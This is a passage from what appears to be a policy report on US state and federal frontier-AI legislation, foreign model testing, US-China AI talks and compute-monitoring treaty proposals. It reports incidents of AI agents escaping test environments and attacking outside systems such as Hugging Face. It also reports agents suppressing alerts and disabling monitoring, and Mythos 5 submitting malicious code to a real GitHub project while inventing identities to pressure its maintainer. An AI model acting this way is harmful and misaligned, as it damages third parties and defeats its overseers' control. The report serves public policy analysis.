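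| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must disclose | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million and used over 10^26 operations | Safety plan, audit results, and safety incidents within 72 hours | An independent auditor every year; the attorney general | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation |
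| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model that used over 10^26 operations | Safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The attorney general, without regular audits | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

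The duties therefore weakened before they strengthened. If the computing for a model cost $200 million, a first violation could have cost its developer $20 million under SB 1047, against $1 million under SB 53. The maximum fine in the EU is at least €15 million. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's yearly audit, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws because all of them centre on published safety frameworks. But SB 315 also requires an independent audit every year from 2028, reviving a requirement from California's SB 1047, whose audits would have begun two years earlier. In September 2026, California set rules for how auditors work through two measures, SB 813 and AB 1405. Such rules address a weakness of voluntary audits, in which the company being examined decides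 who is qualified to examine it.

### SB 53 in its first year

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws, argued soon after SB 53 passed that it should not become the national standard. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law offers no systematic way to verify that companies follow their own frameworks. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found that it matched them only partially or vaguely.

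The law's defenders see disclosure as a first stage. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The first expert panels under the Montreal Protocol also produced evidence for the ozone treaties, but on chemicals that scientists could already measure.

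A year into the law, Ziosi and colleagues still think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller reports of serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research. They are sympathetic to the law's approach, and three people involved in the project have since joined organisations with a direct interest in it: one writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the California agency that receives the incident reports, and an adviser is at OpenAI.

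Their concern about incident reports is well founded. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws define a critical safety incident mainly by actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. They also cover cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. An agent that broke into a company's servers and read some files might fit neither description, so its developer could argue that there was nothing to report.

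In October 2026, State Senator Josh Becker announced another bill, the Frontier AI Safety Act. It would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other escapes. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called it the first state lawsuit over the cyber-attacks. Bonta relied on two general laws that long predate AI developers, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains how he applied them.

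California's first claim against OpenAI uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible damage to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

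Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That number came from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of the incidents were cyber-attacks. The complaint also cites the breach of Australian government websites and OpenAI's admission that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

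The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the sum would be:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant

OpenAI spends more than that in half a day searching its own records. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. California also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. The court order Bonta is seeking matters more. It would force OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53 leaves such controls largely to the company's own framework.

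OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out his company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying agents that act against instructions, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, which is relevant to whether California is treating OpenAI fairly but much less relevant to whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate. No court has ruled on either claim.

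Much of the case rests on facts that OpenAI disclosed, and other developers may conclude that what they disclose will be used against them. The European code is meant to avoid this by providing that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a developer that hid an incident would probably be in a worse position than OpenAI if a whistleblower later reported it to the attorney general.

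California also has money at stake. The AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of that investment was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the total helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This dependence gives the state a reason to go easy on the two companies, which makes the suit more striking.

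### Three bills in Congress

The federal bills grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an outside audit every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) explains that Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

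The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license private organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

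Trahan revised the bill in November, without Obernolte's name on the new version. Two stronger proposals appeared around the same time. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members, one of them a Republican, published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner had used the name SAFE AI Act for a different proposal in July (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The table follows the comparison in Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), with the details of FRONTIER's emergency power from Crowell & Moring.

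| Bill | Who tests | Who may block a model | Safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | The commerce secretary, by emergency order if there is "an imminent catastrophic risk" | No binding federal standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose approval every advanced model needs before release | A licence for each model |
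| SAFE, draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | The government sets standards that models must meet |

Under FRONTIER, a developer could release a model unless the commerce secretary stepped in. Under MONITOR, it would have to wait for permission, as a drug company does for a new medicine. Hashim and colleagues think this would formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Having a statute would also at least let a developer find out which office decides. Schiff argued in October that competition makes voluntary safeguards hard to sustain because a company that slows down for safety risks falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

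SAFE is the only one of the three to use government testers. Its evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and unlike the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, they would not depend on the developer for access. They would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release, so the testing would cover an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal while doing research inside OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because it happened during a test, so the evaluators would also have needed to inspect the test environment.

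The SAFE draft would let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt models. If it became law in January 2027, the main duties would begin in July 2028, the same year as the first audits in Illinois. An agency needs time to write standards and hire evaluators, as the EU's AI Office has found, but several generations of models could appear in the meantime.

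Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require rules within 90 days. Developers would have to be able to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to outside users and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the attack that prompted it.

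### Should federal rules replace state ones?

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on a subject. A weak federal law that preempted state laws would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now and could prevent California or Illinois from adding more.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. A president cannot repeal state laws, but in December 2025 Trump tried to discourage them with an executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) reports on a bill by six senators to undo the order.

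The June 2026 draft was another attempt at preemption, with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop models, but it would have let states regulate how people use them. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, objected to preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

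FRONTIER, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a similar bargain that would have overridden state AI laws while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models and imposing a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

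The bargain soon lost support among Democrats. ARI (2026) and other campaign groups asked Senate leaders that month for a federal "floor", a minimum that states could exceed. Trahan adopted this approach in November, so her revised bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal minimum. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main bills now preempts stronger state laws.

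The White House argues that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would hold back American companies. For frontier developers, the conflicts are still fairly minor. A company may have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but it can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline, and it can base its published frameworks on the same internal work. The objection would be stronger if one state required something that another prohibited, or if 50 states each sent their own auditors.

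### What the companies supported and opposed

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that it would slow innovation and push engineers out of California, and that rules on the risks it addressed should be federal. Meta warned that the bill would discourage companies from publishing their models' weights, since a developer could be held responsible for what others did with them. Anthropic asked for amendments and got several. It then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although the company was not certain.

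Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, while two industry associations opposed it. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the European code or a federal testing agreement as meeting California's requirements. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the final RAISE Act and repeated their preference for a federal law, though a political fund backed by OpenAI's president campaigned against the act's sponsor.

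OpenAI's position on audits changed more clearly in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, backed the part of FRONTIER that requires independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal audit mandate.

In October, Anthropic offered Congress its own bill. It would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

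Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause losses above $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The bill would also override some state laws.

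The companies may have taken these positions because they have come to accept oversight, in which case their support should hold as bills get stronger. Or they may merely prefer weak rules to strong ones and would back the mildest bill that seemed likely to pass. Anthropic's response to SB 53 fits the second explanation, because it gave a law without audits the full endorsement it had withheld from SB 1047. Anthropic's own bill also fits. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "weaker" than FRONTIER, though he also found it reasonable and said it went further than other frontier developers had gone.

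But a company that wanted only weak rules had little reason to ask for mandatory audits in the autumn of 2026, when the law in force in California required none. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also included mandatory audits. The threat of stricter rules may explain the change, as it did when DuPont accepted limits on CFCs in 1986. OpenAI backed FRONTIER's audits while the bill still restricted state laws, so it may have accepted audits in exchange for a single national rule.

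The companies more consistently resist giving officials the power to stop a model. In June, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, without published criteria. Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department might have had to persuade a judge first. A company can want a fair procedure without opposing oversight, but the bill also sets a very high threshold of danger, which a government might not be able to prove before the harm occurred.

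Trahan's revision tests the two explanations better than anything the companies have said so far. If OpenAI still supports compulsory audits in a bill that lets states add stricter rules, its interest in a single national rule cannot fully explain that support.

### The votes a federal law would need

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They will have enough votes to pass a bill in the House, but opponents in the Senate can filibuster most bills, prolonging debate indefinitely to prevent a vote. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans.

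Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. In September Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". His administration has opposed binding safety rules, although the accord he signed that month leaves open the possibility that its steps will eventually become law.

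Some Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2026, said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Democrats also disagree among themselves about licences and liability. The National Law Review expects that many proposals will not become law before the 2028 elections, and that rules for frontier AI have a better chance if sponsors attach them to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the defence budget.

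Congress can obtain information without passing a law. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to them within 48 hours of detection. The companies could ignore such a request in 2026, but from January 2027 the same leaders will be able to issue subpoenas, which need neither 60 votes in the Senate nor the president's signature.

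## Foreign inspection of AI developers: Britain, the United States and China

Britain's AISI, which tests models by agreement with their developers, has come closer than any other foreign body to inspecting American AI companies regularly. In September 2026 the American government asked two of these companies to make AISI wait.

### Washington asks to go first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 but gave it only to approved American organisations, so AISI did not receive it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. British officials worried that American developers were becoming protectionist. At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Mint, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete,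 mentioned both companies' decisions in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The two companies had launched three more models on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The same day, Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was in New York to present Britain as an "honest broker" on AI.

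A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official said the government had treated every new frontier model this way "because they're American companies".

The security argument has some merit, since a model that finds unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them. The request also concerned the order of testing and did not exclude Britain permanently. But it had no published deadline, and if the American review lasted until launch day, AISI's results would come too late to influence the release.

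It is unclear whether the request also explains why AISI never received Mythos 5.1. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was working with the American government to give more "domestic and international partners" access (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The government had already restricted the previous version, Mythos 5. When it lifted its export controls on 30 June, Anthropic could restore that model only to a small group of approved American organisations (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The restriction on Mythos 5.1 therefore looks more like a continuation of that arrangement than a decision Anthropic made alone.

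The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that when Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

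### What Britain's access depends on

No treaty gives Britain a right to inspect American models, so the American government could interrupt the testing with a request that had no published legal basis. The companies had good reason to comply, because the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models offline three months earlier. Britain regained its access through lobbying, but could lose it again if the American government made another such request.

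Britain also has little comparable access to offer in return. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so American inspectors do not need Britain's permission to examine its models. Britain's main contribution is the quality of AISI's work.

That work is useful to Americans. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published findings about a July test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the attack failed. Kumari reports that Anthropic then restarted the model from a point in the record of the test, and that it began the attack in 83% of the reruns, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 carried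 on after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test.

By then the American testing centre had stopped publishing its assessments, so a foreign institute was giving the American public information that its own government was not providing. Even so, the United States was reluctant to let one of its closest intelligence partners go first, and it would be far more reluctant to admit inspectors from China.

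### A dialogue and an incident channel with China

In San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI, and their officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Officials then planned a meeting for September, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first such dialogue under Trump.

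During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The White House said the countries had "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two sides "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

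The White House also claimed the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. The ministry's English text uses "AI" throughout. Neither government defined an "incident", which matters much more than this harmless disagreement over a name. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer in each country.

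Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company. China might think the American government was attacking it, and a quick message through the channel could help prevent retaliation. But the American government could only pass on what it knew, and OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until eight days after it began. An incident channel between governments therefore depends on companies reporting quickly to their own governments. China would also have to take the American explanation on trust, since the agreement does not provide for inspecting the logs.

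Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Bessent had earlier met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Xi called for better coordination on AI's risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

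The main result that American officials reported concerned military AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The dialogue gives each side someone to talk to, which is a modest gain, but it gives neither country access to the other's developers. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips, and China objected. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him freer to approve discussions, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

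### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would examine national governments, not AI companies. Each government would license and inspect the developers on its territory. The organisation would check whether the government's laws met an agreed standard and whether its regulator enforced them.

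Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines. The United States can bar foreign airlines from starting new American routes if their home state supervises them poorly, so weak supervision hurts a state's own airlines.

Under Trager and colleagues' plan, members could ban imports of goods made with the help of AI from an uncertified country and refuse to sell that country specialised chips. If certified governments had to require developers to let a public body test dangerous models, and one country's regulator never imposed this requirement, the organisation could withdraw that country's certificate. All the country's companies would then risk losing customers abroad.

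The plan would be easier to accept than direct inspection because an American company's secrets would stay with American officials. But the organisation would learn about dangerous models only indirectly, and a government with good laws and a reputable regulator could still quietly exempt its most important developer.

The trade penalty would also be hard to apply if AI becomes part of most design, accounting and customer service, because almost every product would then have some AI in its supply chain. The Montreal Protocol's import bans were easier to apply because a refrigerator either contained CFCs or did not. Few countries could afford to stop buying from both the United States and China, so the plan probably needs at least one of them to join and enforce it.

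### Checking what the chips have done

A second group of proposals would have inspectors monitor large computing sites directly. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit designed a way to check whether a developer has trained a forbidden model without handing the model to the inspectors. (Chinchilla was a language model made by DeepMind.)

Each chip would regularly record a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory, a short code calculated from the weights that can't be used to recover them. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would choose some chips at random and ask the developer which run had produced their fingerprints. To test the answer, they would repeat a small part of that run on a computer that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. A fingerprint that matched no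 declared run would suggest secret training.

As in a nuclear plant, inspectors could rely on a random sample. If a site has 100,000 chips and the developer has used 1,000 of them for a secret run, each randomly chosen chip has a 1% chance of being one of the 1,000. The chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The calculation works only if inspectors know where all the chips are. Shavit therefore proposed tracking chips from the factory. The method also assumes that the chips' records are accurate, so chipmakers would have to build in protection against tampering.

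Baker, who had earlier reviewed the nuclear record, tried to reduce this dependence on any one device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that defeated the chips' own security might still be exposed by the traffic between machines or by an engineer who reported it. The plan needs substantial research before governments could rely on it.

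These systems can check how much computing power a developer has used and, to some extent, what for. They could support a limit on training or a rule that large models must undergo tests, but they would not show how good the tests were.

### An agreement to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that believes AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, wants inspections to enforce a halt to developing such AI. Its researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitored those between 10^22 and 10^24. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in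 Biden's 2023 order, so frontier developers could no longer train models as they do now.

Owners of more than 16 advanced chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, would have to move them to declared sites, where a technical body set up by the coalition would monitor them. The reason for so low a number is easier to see from the time a training run takes:

time = operations needed ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

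An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer uses 40% of that capacity, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, and a thousand chips would take about a month.

The coalition could also demand inspections of suspected secret sites, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can. If a state persisted with dangerous training, other members could respond with measures from trade restrictions to force. The draft would also prohibit some research, because better methods let a developer build the same model with fewer operations.

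| Proposal | Who inspects | What a state must reveal | What it gets in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | An international organisation, which audits national regulators | Its AI laws and evidence that it enforces them | Trade in AI-related goods and possibly chips |
| Monitoring of computing sites | A treaty body or other member states | Large sites, the number of chips and records of their use | Evidence that rivals are keeping to the same rules |
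| MIRI draft | A technical body created by the coalition | Nearly all advanced chips, chip production and some research | Evidence that no rival is building superintelligence, and continued use of existing AI |

MIRI's draft would require the most from, and offer the least to, a government that does not share MIRI's fear of superintelligence. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone would gladly give up a lead in building it, but one that expects AI to bring wealth and military strength would see the treaty mainly as a loss. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) reported Bessent's view that the United States "must stay ahead". MIRI's researchers accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

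### Spies, unequal rivals and hidden chips

Inspectors in a data centre could be spies, and a theft there would be worse than one at a nuclear or chemical plant, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product, while a chemist who sees a reactor may learn only part of a process. Shavit's fingerprints would let inspectors do most checks without access to the weights. The reruns are more sensitive because the trusted computer has to handle real weights and data, and each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the computer.

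Monitoring equipment could arouse suspicion. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American politicians proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China would probably not trust monitoring features designed only by an American company, and the United States would not trust Chinese ones. Jointly designed devices that both countries could take apart might solve this, but they would take time to develop.

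American companies also have more advanced chips than Chinese companies, and the most powerful chip that China can buy from Nvidia under licence is the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A freeze would preserve the American lead, and a full inventory could expose chips that China had obtained in breach of American export controls. China might therefore ask for looser controls before opening its data centres, but American officials regard those controls as the main protection of their lead.

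Unequal terms need not prevent an agreement. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections that the nuclear powers largely escaped, partly because the United States and Britain offered in 1967 to accept inspections of their own civilian nuclear sites. Poorer countries joined the Montreal Protocol in return for money and ten extra years to comply. But China is a nuclear power and a leading AI developer, so the United States cannot treat it like West Germany in 1967. The United States would have to offer China something valuable, such as chips or equal access to American data centres.

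American testers can already examine some Chinese models without a treaty, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The US testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing China's permission. Chinese testers, however, cannot download GPT-6 Astra or Mythos. If the two countries agreed to let each other examine models before release, American companies would therefore give up more secrecy than those Chinese developers. The exchange would be more even for models that companies use only internally, because neither side can see the other's.

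A state might also cheat by building a data centre that it never declares. Today's largest sites are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and give off heat that satellites can detect. Investigators can also look for missing chips in sales and customs records, although smuggling has already tested these checks.

Smaller sites are a harder problem. One hundred groups of 16 chips, each small enough to escape MIRI's rule, could together perform 10^24 operations in about 18 days at the same 40% of capacity. Slow connections between the sites would make this take longer, and buying 1,600 chips might attract attention, but evasion would still be possible.

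Progress in training methods makes evasion easier each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would need an eighth as many in two years. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to address this, but research is much harder to monitor than chips. To enforce the ban, governments would have to watch researchers, including those who work on a laptop or publish nothing.

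The proposals can be useful without catching every cheat. If the danger comes mainly from the largest training runs, a system that reliably found those would give rivals some confidence. Inspecting data centres will no longer provide that confidence if a few thousand chips become enough to train a dangerous model.

### Armies outside the rules

Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian AI because they thought states would accept that more easily. But a government could then move a dangerous project into a defence laboratory, outside the organisation's reach. Monitoring computing sites could partly close this gap, because inspectors could count the chips at a military site without learning what the chips were used for. They still could not verify a limit on training there. MIRI's plan cannot exempt armed forces, because it is meant to prevent superintelligence, including one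 built by a military.

Existing AI agreements mostly exclude the military. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries that join must ensure that their public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. For private companies, each country can either apply the treaty's obligations or take other suitable measures. The treaty excludes national defence and does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect national security.

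It therefore binds a tax office that uses AI more directly than it binds a frontier developer, and it does not apply to armies at all. The EU's AI Act has a similar military exemption. In both cases, governments were protecting a power they had not agreed to share, even with close allies.

Agreements on military AI have been weak. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed a non-binding declaration on the responsible use of military AI, but the United States and China did not.

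The Shenzhen understanding goes further in one respect, because the two strongest AI powers both accepted it. According to Bessent, AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", but "major" is vague. He also said that no major operation should be "launched" without human involvement, but a commander could meet that condition by ordering an attack in which drones chose their own targets. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

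The promise would also be difficult to verify. A foreign inspector who examined a drone could not easily tell whether a person had to approve each strike, and a software update could remove that step after the inspector left. The Pentagon would probably have to change little to keep the promise, since its own policy on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human responsibility in warfare, but neither had passed by late November.

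### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

In 2026 the United States also had to decide whether a private company could limit how the government used AI. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the armed forces used its model Claude on classified networks. The company's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes".

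Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, which would keep it out of military contracts, or to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to require safety reports. Amodei refused, and pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon and claimed that it contained comparable limits.

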